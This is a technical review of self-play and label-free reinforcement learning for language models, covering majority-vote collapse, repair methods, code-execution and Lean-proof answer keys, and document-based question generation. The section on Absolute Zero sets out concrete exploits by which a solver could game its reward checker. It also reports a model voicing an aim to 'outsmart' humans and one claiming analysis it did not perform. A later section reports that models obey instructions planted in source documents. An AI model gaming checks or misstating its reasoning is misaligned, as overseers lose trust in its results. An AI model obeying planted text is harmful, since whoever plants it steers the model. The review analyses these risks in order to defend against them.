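- **Self-certainty.** This reward measures how far the model's predictions are from treating every possible next token as equally likely. It degraded slowly, as majority voting did, but in further tests it also brought little improvement.

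Majority voting avoids the first two failures because it looks only at the final answer, so neither brevity nor repetition earns anything directly.

### Time to collapse as a diagnostic

Models differ widely in how long they can train on their own votes before collapsing, and He and colleagues use this as a test for choosing a base model. Their Model Collapse Step is the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of individual rewards that match those based on the correct answers. It approaches zero when nearly all rollouts agree on wrong answers.

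The test deliberately uses settings that cause fast collapse. Seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families lasted between 14 and 195 steps before collapsing. Those that lasted longer tended to gain more from ordinary training on true answers. The number of steps correlated more strongly with that gain than a common alternative did, the gap between a model's accuracy on one attempt and its chance of at least one correct answer in 256. Testing all seven took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training them on true answers.

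He and colleagues list the test as needing no true answers, but it uses reward accuracy, which can't be calculated without them. The test does save computation. The evidence for it comes from only seven models, three of which collapsed within eight steps of one another, so it is better at separating strong candidates from weak ones than at ranking similar models.

### When R-Zero starts to decline

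R-Zero's labels become less accurate during training and its performance eventually declines, but Huang and colleagues found no single level of label accuracy at which the decline begins. Their 0.6-billion-parameter model performed best at step 15, when 70.6% of its labels were correct, and then got worse. The 4-billion-parameter model improved until step 45, when only 48.8% of its labels were correct, and its performance dropped sharply by step 60.

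The version with one network in both roles also peaked at step 15. Its average maths score then fell from 47.3 to 43.9 by step 60. With separate networks, the score rose from 48.1 to 49.1 before dropping to 46.5.

Huang and colleagues suggest that training only on self-generated data may itself be harmful, because a model can produce less varied outputs or amplify its own biases. They did not test this explanation separately.

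The filter is another possible cause. It removes the questions with the largest majorities, the kind that Shafayat and colleagues kept to make training stable. This could help explain why R-Zero declined within 60 solver steps, while the decline in training on DAPO-MATH took hundreds of steps, although the runs also differed in other ways.

The distribution of the errors may also matter, because wrong labels harm training more when they all reinforce the same kind of mistake than when they partly cancel out.

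Model size has no consistent effect on how long a model lasts. Larger models lasted longer in R-Zero. In the experiments by He and colleagues, which used a fixed set of problems, Qwen3-1.7B-Base lasted longer than Qwen3-4B-Base, and a 3-billion-parameter OctoThinker model outlasted the 8-billion-parameter version by about 40 steps. R-Zero matches questions to each model's ability, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

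### Repairs that slow the loop

Several fixes still rely only on votes but make them depend less on the latest model. The simplest is to collect votes once, from the original model, and keep those labels throughout training. Shafayat and colleagues found that this made training much more stable and reached about the same accuracy as the best achieved with fresh votes. However, the labels cannot improve with the model. In self-play, the original model would also have to label each new question, including those the proposer wrote to challenge a stronger solver.

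M-GRPO updates the labels slowly by keeping a second copy of the model, whose weights are a running average of the current model's. Typically, the copy moves 1% of the way towards the current model at each step. It supplies a quarter of the rollouts in each vote, so a sudden change in the current model has less effect on the label. Bai and colleagues report that on MATH-500, accuracy with ordinary voting peaked at 79.2% and fell to 47.5% by the end of training, while M-GRPO ended at 79.7%. M-GRPO prevented the drop but barely improved on the earlier peak, which is expected because it makes the labels more stable without adding evidence about which answers are correct.

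TTRL-Guard, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, watches for correct answers that are about to disappear. Its warning signal is the flip rate, which measures how often the winning answer to a problem changes from one step to the next. When Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct trained on MATH-500, 41.1% of samples were correct while winners were changing often, but only 3.3% were once the changes had stopped. TTRL-Guard responds in three ways:

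- It reduces the reward on problems where the winner changes often.
- It gives a small reward to losing answers that have at least a quarter of the votes.
- It skips some updates on problems where one answer has taken over after a contest.

With this method, the share of problems on which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct lost accuracy fell from 60.2% to 28.0%. The flip rate doesn't show whether the surviving answer is right, because answers also stop changing when a correct one wins. The method limits the damage from bad votes but also holds back some good ones.

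EVOL-RL, a method from 2025, still uses the majority vote to decide which answers count as correct, but it also rewards novelty. Among rollouts with the same answer, those whose reasoning differs from the rest get a higher reward. This counters the loss of variety and may keep alternative approaches available for later problems. It does not directly favor a correct answer that is in the minority.

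### Repairs that seek a second opinion

Other repairs look for errors that a simple vote would miss. In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues have the model answer a question and a rephrased version of it, then use agreement between the two to score responses. He and colleagues give a formula in which a response earns one point for matching the majority answer to the original question and another for matching the majority answer to the rephrased one. If the digit problem became "square each digit, then add the results", a solver that had misread the original wording might well answer 44. Rephrasing can expose mistakes that depend on wording, but it cannot help a solver that lacks the necessary mathematics.

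Zhang and colleagues also tested a version with a slowly updated teacher, similar to the second copy in M-GRPO. They report an average gain of 3.31% over other methods that reward a model by its own outputs, and 7.49% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

*Dual Consensus* (2026) uses two votes, one from the model as it is, called the anchor, and one from an explorer, a version of the model altered by unlearning. Each answer's score is the harmonic mean of its shares of the two votes, which is low if either share is low. If a wrong answer gets 60% of the anchor's vote and 5% of the explorer's, while the right answer gets 20% of each, the right answer wins by 0.20 to 0.09.

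The paper proves that this method beats a majority vote, but the proof assumes that unlearning removes most of the support for the wrong answer and much less for the right one. If the explorer still gave the wrong answer 40% of its votes, that answer would win with a score of 0.48. The method's value depends on how often unlearning removes most of the support for real errors, which is an empirical question.

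*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to check solutions as well as write them. After each vote, the model checks a sample of the solutions that reached the majority answer, and the question stays in training only if the model approves more than half of them. The votes also provide the training data for checking, with majority-answer solutions as correct examples and a solution with the least common answer as an incorrect one. When the model judges a solution wrong, it also trains on revising it.

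On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the accuracy of TTRL's labels stayed at around 70%, while CoVerRL's rose from 75% to 88%. Some of that rise may come from dropping harder questions. But CoVerRL also beat TTRL in first-attempt accuracy on four benchmarks, by an average of 2.7 to 3.8 points depending on the model, so the benefit extended beyond the labels. The advantage was 4.7 to 5.9 points after the model had checked and revised its answers.

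The checker remained weak on hard problems. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-1.7B-Base answered 9.8% of questions correctly on the first attempt, and its verdicts were right 48.9% of the time. If those verdicts were on its own first attempts, it accepted at least 45% of the wrong answers, and rejecting every answer would have been right about 90% of the time.

Lin and colleagues compared some of these repairs on the same models and included SCOPE, which weights a model's votes by its confidence in each reasoning step. The table gives average per cent accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC (another American competition) and MATH-500. The models trained on the unlabelled test problems.

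| Method | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.3 | 36.3 | 19.3 |
| TTRL | 24.1 | 42.3 | 57.6 |
| CoVerRL | 27.6 | 43.3 | 58.0 |
| SCOPE | 29.6 | 42.0 | 59.5 |
| TTRL-Guard | 29.2 | 45.5 | 59.7 |

The repairs raise TTRL's scores by at most about 5 points, and the gains are smaller on Qwen3-4B, whose votes were already good. CoVerRL's advantage is also smaller here than in its developers' tests, which used a larger training set and partly different models. Lin and colleagues highlight a 54% relative gain for TTRL-Guard on AIME 2025 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The score rose from 15.6% to 24.1%, which is between two and three more problems solved out of 30.

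### Repairs that bring in new information

Rephrasing, unlearning and self-checking can bring out knowledge that a simple vote leaves unused, but that knowledge still comes from the same network. Yang and colleagues warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to shared errors as it relies less on independent evidence. A second model trained on different data provides evidence that is partly independent.

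RLCCF combines votes from several models. According to the formula in He and colleagues' survey of methods, it weights each model's votes by the size of that model's largest group of matching answers. Suppose one model answers 100 in 9 of 10 rollouts, while two others each answer 44 in 5 of 10 and give varied answers in the rest. The answer 100 gets 9 × 9 = 81 points, and 44 gets 5 × 5 + 5 × 5 = 50. One confident model can therefore outvote two uncertain ones, which helps only if its confidence is justified. Models from the same family may also have learned the same mistakes.

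A few known correct answers provide stronger evidence. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of DAPO-MATH, about 170 labelled problems, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on their other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so stopping there kept most of the gain. But early stopping doesn't correct any of the votes, and it ends the training that self-play was supposed to continue. To keep training safely, a system needs a check on individual answers that is independent of the solver. In JURY-RL, for example, the vote only selects a candidate answer, which a formal proof checker must then confirm.

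## Executed code and proof checkers as the answer key

Running a program gives its actual output, even when many of the solver's rollouts agree on a wrong answer. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) builds a self-play system on this fact. One model writes short Python programs, the interpreter runs them, and the same model learns by reasoning about them. Training started from a single program that returns its input unchanged, though Zhao and colleagues note that the model could have started without it.

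### Three tasks from one program

Every task in Absolute Zero combines a program, an input and an output. The digit problem would look like this:

```python
def f(n):
    return sum(int(d) ** 2 for d in str(n))
```

With 2026 as the input, the output is 44. The solver has to infer one part from the others.

| Task | The solver sees | The solver gives | The check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | the program and 2026 | an output | Does it equal 44? |
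| Abduction | the program and 44 | an input | Does the program turn it into 44? |
| Induction | some inputs with their outputs, and a message | a program | Does it give the right outputs, including for hidden inputs? |

In abduction, the checker accepts any input that gives the required output, even if it isn't the original one. The numbers 226 and 622 also give 44, so both pass. Finding a suitable input can take many attempts, but checking one takes a single run. He and colleagues argue that signals built on this gap between finding and checking may avoid the limits of a model's own confidence, and they report preliminary evidence.

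For induction, the proposer takes a stored program, writes several new inputs and adds a message to help the solver. The interpreter computes the outputs. The solver might see that 13 gives 10, 25 gives 29 and 304 gives 25, while the system holds back 41, 99 and 2026. A program that only lists the three visible answers would fail on the hidden inputs.

Before a new program becomes a deduction or abduction task, it has to pass three checks:

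1. Validity. The program must run on its input without an error and return something.
2. Safety. The program must not use any item on a list of forbidden modules and functions, such as `subprocess`, `threading` and `sys.exit`. The list also includes `random`, `time` and `datetime`, which can make the output vary.
3. Determinism. Two calls with the same input must give the same output.

The system stores programs that pass, even those that earned the proposer no reward, and gives the proposer six stored examples for each new task it writes. For induction tasks, every input must produce a valid output, but the message can contain any text.

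### Gains in code and mathematics

Zhao and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 coding model and tested them on three coding and six maths benchmarks. The table gives average scores in per cent before and after training. The overall gain is the mean of the code and maths gains.

| Model | Code | Maths | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B coder | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 5.7 |
| 7B coder | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 10.2 |
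| 14B coder | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 13.2 |

Larger models gained more in maths, but gains in code were about the same at every size, even though all the training tasks were about code. Other models in the comparison, trained on human-collected coding problems, improved in maths by only 0.65 points on average. The 7B coder's overall score of 50.4 was 1.8 points above that of the best earlier model of its size, which had trained on 57,000 curated examples.

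The maths gains call for some caution. About 6 points of the 7B coder's 15.2-point gain come from solving 13 more problems out of 100 on the three smallest tests (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC). The coder also started from a low level, scoring 54.0% on MATH-500 before training and 72.6% after. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model from the same family, scored 76.4%. Self-play may have brought out mathematics that the coder had already learned but used poorly. The method added only 3.2 points to Llama-3.1-8B, which started at 16.0.

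All three kinds of task contributed. With the 7B base model, the full system scored 46.8 overall, compared with 43.8 without induction and 43.3 with deduction alone. Leaving the proposer untrained lowered the score less, to 45.4.

### What a matching output establishes

Running a program establishes what output it produced for a given input, but not whether the task was worth learning. Zhao and colleagues tried to make tasks harder by asking the model to build new programs out of old ones. The model often wrote a program that just returned the old program's result. The interpreter still computed every answer correctly, but these tasks were no harder than the old ones.

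Execution also cannot detect whether a program does what its author meant. Suppose the proposer intends to add up the squares of the digits but writes code that squares their sum. The interpreter prints 100 for 2026, which is the right answer for that program. This does no harm in deduction and abduction, because the question is about the program itself. In induction, the message may describe the intended function while the examples come from the actual one, so a solver that follows the message fails.

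The system also doesn't check the solver's reasoning, because the reward depends only on the final answer and its format. When Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, they found a response in which the stated aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", which they call an "uh-oh moment". One strange passage from an 8-billion-parameter model is not evidence of a plan, but the reward doesn't discourage such text if the answer is correct.

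In a less dramatic example, the trained 14B coder had to find the input to a program that encodes a well-known number puzzle. The model restated the conditions and answered 4 and 13 without deriving the pair, claiming that "detailed analysis" or running the code led to it. The answer is correct, so the checker would accept it, but the model may have remembered it.

Zhao and colleagues noticed that some programs contained global variables that revealed the answer to the task. They tried removing these variables, but performance on the self-play tasks dropped, possibly because the proposer could not anticipate the change. In the final system, they removed the variables only from the initial programs.

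### When the output depends on more than the input

An answer key made by running code is reliable only if the program gives the same output every time. Python programs that use sets can break this condition, because the order of strings in a set can change each time the interpreter starts, though it stays the same while the interpreter is running. The determinism check that Zhao and colleagues print in their paper calls the function twice in one run, so a program that turns a set of strings into a list can pass and still give a different list later.

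Running the program in two fresh interpreters is a better check, but it can still miss output that varies between runs. A set of two words has only two possible orders, so two runs agree about half the time. Fixing the seed for Python's hashing, which determines the order, removes this source of variation.

Side effects are harder to catch. The printed check rejects a function that adds 1 to a global counter and returns the count, because the second call returns a different number. But it accepts a function that adds an item to a global list and returns the list. Both calls return the same list object, so the results compare as equal even though the second call added another item. Running each call in a separate process would prevent this.

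Decimal numbers cause the opposite error, in which the checker rejects a reasonable answer. Python computes 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004, so a solver that answers 0.3 gets no reward. Absolute Zero compares values instead of text, so it accepts sets written in a different order, or 0.5 in place of 1/2, but its printed code makes no allowance for rounding. Adding one would fix this case, at the risk of accepting answers that are close but wrong.

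### Tests as the answer key

Many programming tasks have no reference program to run. The usual substitute is a set of tests, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should give. In self-play, a model has to write these tests as well as the code.

The expected outputs are then pseudo-labels. If the solver reads the digit problem as "square the sum of the digits", it may write a test that expects 100 for 2026. Its mistaken program passes this test, and a correct program fails. Execution doesn't catch the error, because the code and the test come from the same misreading. Absolute Zero avoids this problem in induction by computing the expected outputs with the original program.

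Training on generated tests has had mixed results. Zhao and colleagues' comparison includes AceCoder, a 2025 method that creates test cases automatically. The version of AceCoder that scores code by a fixed rule raised the coding average of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder from 56.6 to 60.0 but lowered that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 56.3 to 55.4. CodeR1, which trained a close variant of the Instruct model on only 2,000 problems from the programming site LeetCode, reached 60.5. The methods differ in many ways, so these scores don't measure how many of AceCoder's tests were wrong.

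Correct tests can still be too weak. The misreading of the digit problem gives the right output for any number with at most one non-zero digit, so it passes tests with 7, 50 and 100, which are natural choices for quick examples. Random tests would be much stronger. Only 18 of the numbers from 1 to 99 have a single non-zero digit, so the chance that three random tests from that range all miss the mistake is about 0.6%.

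Absolute Zero prompts the proposer for inputs that cover the whole range of the program's behaviour, but doesn't check that they do. The hidden inputs stop a solver from memorising the visible answers, but they can't expose a mistake that none of them triggers. HumanEval+, one of the coding benchmarks in the evaluation, adds many more tests to an older benchmark because wrong programs were passing the original ones.

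A solver might also tamper with the check itself. Absolute Zero's printed checkers insert the solver's text into Python code and run it, which leaves at least three openings:

- In deduction, the solver could answer `f(2026)` instead of 44. Python would run the function and find that the values match.
- In abduction, the answer `0) or (True` would turn the comparison into one that always succeeds.
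- In induction, the solver's program could return an object that Python treats as equal to everything.

These are weaknesses in the code as printed, and a solver would have to happen upon one before training could reinforce it. The list of forbidden modules would not block them, since none of the three needs a module. Zhao and colleagues recommend running code through an outside sandbox service, which protects the computer. To protect the reward, the checker also has to read the solver's answer as plain data and make the comparison where the solver's code cannot reach it.

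### Votes that need a proof

Some systems run code without using it as the answer key. In *Agent0* (Xia, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the solver can write Python partway through a solution, see the result and continue, but the answer key is still the most common of ten final answers. Running code prevents arithmetic errors, but if most of the solutions misread the question, they can agree on a wrong answer, which then becomes the key. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that these labels can be wrong and make smaller training updates when agreement is low.

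Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, also start with a vote but reward the winning answer only if the proof checker Lean confirms it. One question goes through these steps:

1. The solver answers eight times, and the most common answer becomes the candidate.
2. A language model translates the question and the candidate answer into a formal Lean statement, with up to eight attempts.
3. Another language model compares the translations with the original and selects one that it considers faithful.
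4. A third model makes up to 16 attempts at a proof, and Lean checks them.
5. If Lean accepts a proof, the rollouts that gave the candidate answer earn 1 and the others earn 0.

JURY-RL took its training questions from the MATH dataset (7,500 problems with the answers withheld), so it is not a full self-play system. The table gives average percentage scores on nine benchmarks covering maths, code, following instructions and general knowledge.

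| Model | Before training | Majority vote | JURY-RL | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.0 | 32.6 | 35.4 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.0 | 30.9 | 31.9 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 41.4 | 43.9 | 43.9 |

JURY-RL's average scores were higher than voting's on all three models and roughly matched those from training on true answers. With Qwen2.5-7B, however, training on true answers scored higher on the hardest maths (18.3% against 13.8% on AIME 2024), while JURY-RL scored higher on general knowledge.

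### Why translation is the weak point

Chen and colleagues found that only 84.5% of the answers the Lean system confirmed on the training questions were correct, even though Lean does not accept invalid proofs. The system confirmed 88.0% of the correct candidates. A language-model judge accepted 96.1% of them, but only 75.9% of the answers it accepted were correct. If half of all candidates are correct, these figures imply a false-positive rate of about 16% for the Lean system and 31% for the judge.

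Chen and colleagues attribute the errors to the steps before the proof. Lean checks a formal statement that a language model translated from the original problem. If the model translates the digit problem as "square the sum of the digits", the formal statement will have 100 as the answer, and Lean will correctly confirm it. The solver is also a language model, so it may well make the same mistake.

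A translation can also subtly change a problem's meaning. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the problem asks for the maximum of xy(72 − 3x − 4y), where x and y are positive and 3x + 4y is less than 72. The Lean statement says that 1152 is the supremum, the smallest number that no value exceeds. Unlike a maximum, a supremum doesn't have to be one of the values. Here the two are the same, because x = 8 and y = 6 give 1152. But there is no largest number below 1, and if a problem asked for it, the same style of translation would mean that an answer of 1 could be proved in Lean.

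Lean's conventions can also lead to wrong answers. Its main mathematics library defines both division by zero and the supremum of an unbounded set of real numbers as zero. If a translation leaves out a constraint and the quantity being maximized becomes unbounded, the wrong answer 0 may be provable.

The model that compares the translation with the original is supposed to catch such errors. Of the translations it approved, 87.7% were faithful on MATH-500 and 80% to 82% on two outside benchmarks. JURY-RL still relies on a judge, which decides whether two statements mean the same thing instead of whether an answer is right. This may be an easier question. An unfaithful translation also does harm only if it makes a wrong answer provable.

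More proof attempts let the system confirm more correct answers, but they don't fix statements that misrepresent the original question. With one attempt per statement, the system confirmed about 30% of correct answers, and with 16 attempts it confirmed nearly 90%. The share of confirmed answers that were correct stayed at around 85% throughout.

When the translator produces nothing usable, as happened on 4.6% of MATH-500 problems and a third of AIME 2025 problems, there is no statement to prove and so no false reward. Chen and colleagues therefore describe failed translations as conservative errors. But a fluent mistranslation that passes the comparison can still lead to a false reward.

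### When no proof appears

A proof search can fail even when the answer is right, because the translation may have failed or the proof may have been too hard to find. Before training, 47% of the candidates in a run with Qwen2.5-7B remained unproved, so it matters a great deal how a system treats these cases.

When the majority answer was rewarded even though it was unproved, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 34.2, well below the 41.4 it reached with ordinary voting. Giving no reward to any answer in these cases raised the average to 43.2. JURY-RL instead uses a rule, ResZero, that slightly penalises the unproved majority answer and rewards each of the other answers according to its share of the remaining votes.

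Suppose four of eight rollouts correctly answer 44, three answer 100 and one answers 40, but the prover finds no proof for 44. With the settings from the experiments, ResZero assigns a reward of about −0.003 to each 44, +0.086 to each 100 and −0.25 to the 40. After GRPO rescales these rewards, each rollout that wrongly answered 100 gets an advantage of about +0.84. If 100 had been right and 44 wrong, the same rule would have reinforced the correct minority answer.

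The balance between these cases changes during training. The majority answer was correct on 50.9% of questions at the start of that run and 67.9% by step 400. If the system misses 12% of correct answers throughout, about one in eight unproved majorities was correct at the start and more than one in four at the end. ResZero therefore applies less often as training continues, but it penalises correct answers in a growing share of the cases where it applies. Its average was still higher than giving no reward, by 0.7 points on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.9 points on Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

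Verifying answers with proofs is also slow. An ordinary training step took about 100 seconds, and checking 128 new questions with Lean added about 200 seconds. JURY-RL stores its verdicts and reuses them when a question and answer recur, which happens often with a fixed set of 7,500 questions. This would save much less time in self-play, where the proposer keeps writing new questions.

Writing the tasks formally from the start avoids errors in translating them from English. Minimo, a 2024 system, trains one agent to state conjectures in a formal language and another to prove them. A provable statement can still be pointless, so Self-Guided Self-Play, a 2026 system, adds a guide model to score the generated tasks.

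### Programs that produce videos

Zhao and colleagues suggest extending their method to other environments, including simulated worlds. Zhu and colleagues do this in Tempo-Zero, whose programs simulate scenes such as billiards, falling dominoes and traffic lights. A program's record of events gives the correct answer to each question and the exact time of the event that determines it.

An answer computed from the simulation can be correct but depend on events missing from the solver's frames. The solver receives at most 64 frames, and in the longest videos 28.6% of events begin and end between two frames. A program might therefore count three events when only two are visible. Tempo-Zero limits its questions to events that appear in at least one frame, then recomputes each answer from the frames alone. This second step removed fewer than 1% of the 49,525 possible questions.

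Another check removes questions that don't require following the order of events. The system recomputes each answer with the events reversed and again with them shuffled, and drops the question if the answer stays the same both times. This removed 9% of the remaining questions, many of them about counting.

When the proposer rewrites a question in its own words, fixed rules check that exactly one option is correct, that the wrong options differ clearly from it, and that the wording does not reveal the answer. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the share of proposals that passed rose from 80.7% to 94.9% during training. An ambiguous question might still pass, because such rules can't fully check what a sentence means.

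Tempo-Zero also partly checks the solver's reasoning. The solver has to cite the events behind its answer and when they happened, and it gets credit for the timing only if it describes the right event. A rule that checked only the timing would have credited many more rollouts, about half of them only for lines that described a different event. When Zhu and colleagues rewarded only the final answer, the 4-billion-parameter model's average score for locating events in real videos fell from 37.0 to 31.3.

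Before training, that score was 25.1, so skills learned from simple animations carried over to real footage. The gain on general questions about real videos was smaller, from 54.7% to 57.7%. The answer keys covered only the twelve kinds of scene the simulators could represent, each with its own rules, drawing routines and question templates.

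## Documents as the answer key

Existing text covers far more subjects than any set of simulators, and much of it states facts that a model can turn into questions. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin et al., 2025) uses such text for self-play. A proposer reads a document, writes a question and takes the answer from the text. A solver sees only the question, and a rule compares its answer with the proposer's.

### How SPICE makes a question

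1. The system draws a passage of up to 5,992 tokens from a collection of 20,000 documents, half of them mathematical and half general.
2. The proposer decides whether the passage suits a multiple-choice question with four options or a free-form question. A free-form answer is a number, an expression or a phrase of up to three words.
3. The proposer writes questions with answers, making up to 1,024 attempts per document to get at least one valid pair. "Valid" only means that the output has the right format and a program can parse it.
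4. The solver answers each question eight times without the document.
5. A program called Math-Verify compares each answer with the key. It recognises equivalent mathematical expressions and requires an exact match for everything else.
6. The solver earns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, while the proposer earns most when half of the answers match.

One network plays both proposer and solver, which works because only the proposer sees the document. If both roles relied on memory, the proposer's answers would be no more reliable than the solver's. Finding the Moon's diameter in a passage that states it is much easier than recalling it, so the proposer can write a better answer key than it could from memory.

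The reward doesn't pass the document's facts on to the solver. Training can only strengthen answers that the solver already gives some of the time, so if all eight answers are wrong, the solver learns nothing about the right one. Some facts may still reach the shared weights, because the proposer quotes the passage in its output and training reinforces that output too.

### A question about an eclipse

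Liu and colleagues show two questions that the proposer wrote about the same passage. The passage gives the diameters of the Sun (1,391,000 km) and the Moon (3,475 km) and the Earth's distance from the Sun (149,600,000 km). It also explains that the Moon must appear the same size as the Sun for an eclipse. At step 50 of training, the proposer asked only for the Moon's diameter.

At step 480, it invented an alien planet whose moon and star have the same diameters as ours. The moon orbits at 374,000 km and produces perfect eclipses, and the question asks roughly how far away the star is. Two objects appear the same size when their distances are in the same ratio as their diameters, so:

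distance to the star = 374,000 × 1,391,000 ÷ 3,475 ≈ 149.7 million km

The key is 149,600,000 km, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, which is close enough to be clearly the best of the four options. But the passage doesn't mention an alien planet. The proposer used this number as the answer, and it was right only because the proposer had put the moon at a suitable distance. That distance, 374,000 km, does not appear in the passage as Liu and colleagues quote it. It is the result of working backwards from 149,600,000 km and rounding.

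If the proposer had put the moon at 748,000 km and kept the same answer in the key, that answer would still have come straight from the document, but the correct one would have been about 299 million km. SPICE's validity check would not have caught the mistake, because it tests only the format.

He et al. class unlabelled text as an external signal because it contains a "latent ground truth" that does not depend on the model's internal state. Their first example is RPT, a 2025 method that rewards a model for predicting the next token of an existing text, so the text supplies both the question and the answer. In SPICE, the text supplies the facts, but a model pairs them with questions, so the answer key is still a pseudo-label.

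The multiple-choice format also hides the mismatch between the key and the calculation. In a free-form version, a solver that correctly worked out 149,707,626 km would fail an exact comparison with the key's 149,600,000 km. In the sample solution from late in training, the solver made a division error, got 149,708,489 and still chose the right option. It could also have chosen that option without any calculation, by recognising the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

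### Training with and without documents

With Qwen3-4B-Base, SPICE reached an average score of 43.9% with documents and 40.7% without them. The model scored 35.8% before training, so self-play without documents produced 4.9 points of the gain and the documents added another 3.2. (The main results give 44.9% for the same model and method, so a difference of one point may not mean much.)

The comparison also changes two things at once, because removing the documents removes the source of both the questions and the answers. Documents could have helped by making the questions more varied, even if the answer keys were no more accurate.

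Liu and colleagues then varied the document type and question format. The table shows average percentage scores, recalculated from the paper's individual results on seven maths and four general benchmarks.

| Training material | Maths | General | All eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| General documents only | 44.4 | 37.0 | 41.7 |
| Maths documents only | 53.6 | 29.8 | 45.0 |
| Multiple choice only | 46.9 | 36.0 | 43.0 |
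| Free-form only | 52.7 | 31.8 | 45.1 |
| Both document types and both formats | 50.6 | 35.0 | 44.9 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that mixing gives the best overall performance in both comparisons. However, their printed overall averages for maths documents alone (43.2) and free-form questions alone (43.7) do not match the individual scores. With the averages recalculated, these two versions do about as well as the mixture. Mixing mainly trades some maths accuracy for better general reasoning.

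Each type of document helped most on the matching type of test. The same may be true of the formats. The general benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice, so practice with that format could explain part of the advantage of multiple-choice training there.

### Keys that are wrong or unsupported

Liu and colleagues write that documents ensure factual accuracy throughout SPICE's self-play. They cite the fall in R-Zero's label accuracy as a weakness of self-play without documents, but they do not report how many of SPICE's answer keys were correct.

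A proposer can copy the wrong number from a table, leave out a condition or make a mistake when combining several facts. Mistakes in combining facts probably become more common as the questions get harder. SPICE prompts the proposer to avoid facts that the text states directly and to combine several concepts instead. This makes the questions better practice, but it excludes those whose answer keys are easiest to get right.

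Images raise the same problem. In *DUEL* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), the proposer looks at an image and writes one statement meant to be true and a slightly altered one meant to be false. The system sets these labels in advance and uses no separate verifier, so the solver loses reward if it correctly rejects a "true" statement that is wrong.

*PageRecall* (2026) is the closest thing to an audit of document-based answers, though it does not involve self-play. It tested a system that answers questions about research papers and cites the pages it relied on. The model that wrote the answers then checked each part of them against only the raw text of the cited pages, and found support for 39 of 67 parts (58%). This figure is uncertain because the model was checking its own answers.

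Whether the pages supported an answer was almost unrelated to whether the answer was correct. A model can give a correct answer from memory and cite a page that doesn't contain it, or follow a page closely and still get the question wrong. An audit of SPICE's answer keys would therefore have to check both support and correctness, and would need the original text. An earlier check in *PageRecall* reread the system's own notes, so it could detect contradictions but not claims the source didn't support.

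Even a careful proposer will copy an error in the source. If a web page misstates the Sun's diameter, a solver that gives the correct figure loses reward. None of the self-play studies discussed here measured how often this happens.

The evidence about deliberately planted text is better. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) examined models that write questions and answers about documents. The questions clustered around a few prominent passages. Headings, markup or inserted text could change what the models asked about. When a document contained text phrased as an instruction, the models tended to obey it in their answers. Removing instruction-like passages reduced average compliance from 88% to 13% and kept nearly all of the clean text. The problem was worse in more capable models when the planted instruction conflicted with the task.

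These experiments tested how models write training data and did not follow the effect through a self-play run, but they suggest that anyone who controls a web page could influence the answer keys of a system that trains on it. *WIST* (2026) applies a design similar to SPICE's to web pages. It skips a document if, for every valid question, the solver's answers either all match the key or all miss it. This removes some documents with bad keys, but a document stays in if some but not all of the solver's answers match a wrong key.

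### Questions that need the missing page

An answer key can match the document and still be wrong for the question as the solver sees it, without the document. Suppose a proposer reads five biographies and asks, "Who is the earliest-born individual?" The biographies give the answer, but the solver cannot tell which people the question is about. SPICE tries to prevent this only by instructing the proposer not to use phrases such as "according to the text" and, for free-form questions, to look for other interpretations.

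The biography example comes from Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Search Self-play*, who added a check for such questions. Their system trains models to use a search engine and starts from the answer:

1. The system draws an answer, such as "Castle Drogo", from a list of 50,000.
2. The proposer searches a copy of Wikipedia and writes a question that leads to that answer. In this case, it asked for a 20th-century castle in Devon by the architect who created a garden at Hestercombe House with Gertrude Jekyll.
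3. Simple rules remove questions that are very short, contain the answer or involved no search.
4. A checker receives the question, the pages that the proposer found and four unrelated pages. It cannot search. If it fails to reach the chosen answer, the system drops the question.
5. The solver makes five attempts, with the search engine but without the proposer's pages. A language model compares each attempt with the chosen answer.

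Starting from an answer avoids extraction mistakes, but it reintroduces some human work. The system generates its own questions, but the 50,000 answers come from public training sets such as Natural Questions and HotpotQA.

Lu and colleagues measured the effect of the check by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with different versions of it. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on three general question sets and four that require several steps. The first row is for the untrained model.

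| Version | General questions | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.2 | 36.5 |
| No check | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| Check with no unrelated pages | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| Check with 1 unrelated page | 58.5 | 36.9 |
| Check with 4 unrelated pages | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| Check with 7 unrelated pages | 57.8 | 35.9 |

Training barely improved the model without the check, but with it, accuracy on general questions rose by around 10 points or more in every version. This is the strongest evidence among these systems that a document or a known answer is not enough to make a question usable.

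The benefit of adding unrelated pages is less certain. The multi-step scores go up and down as the number of pages increases, and each test set contained only 125 to 500 questions, so chance may have helped the version with four pages. By default, the checker was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a much larger model than the one in training, so some of the improvement may come from the checker's greater ability. A 7-billion-parameter model checking its own questions might do less well.

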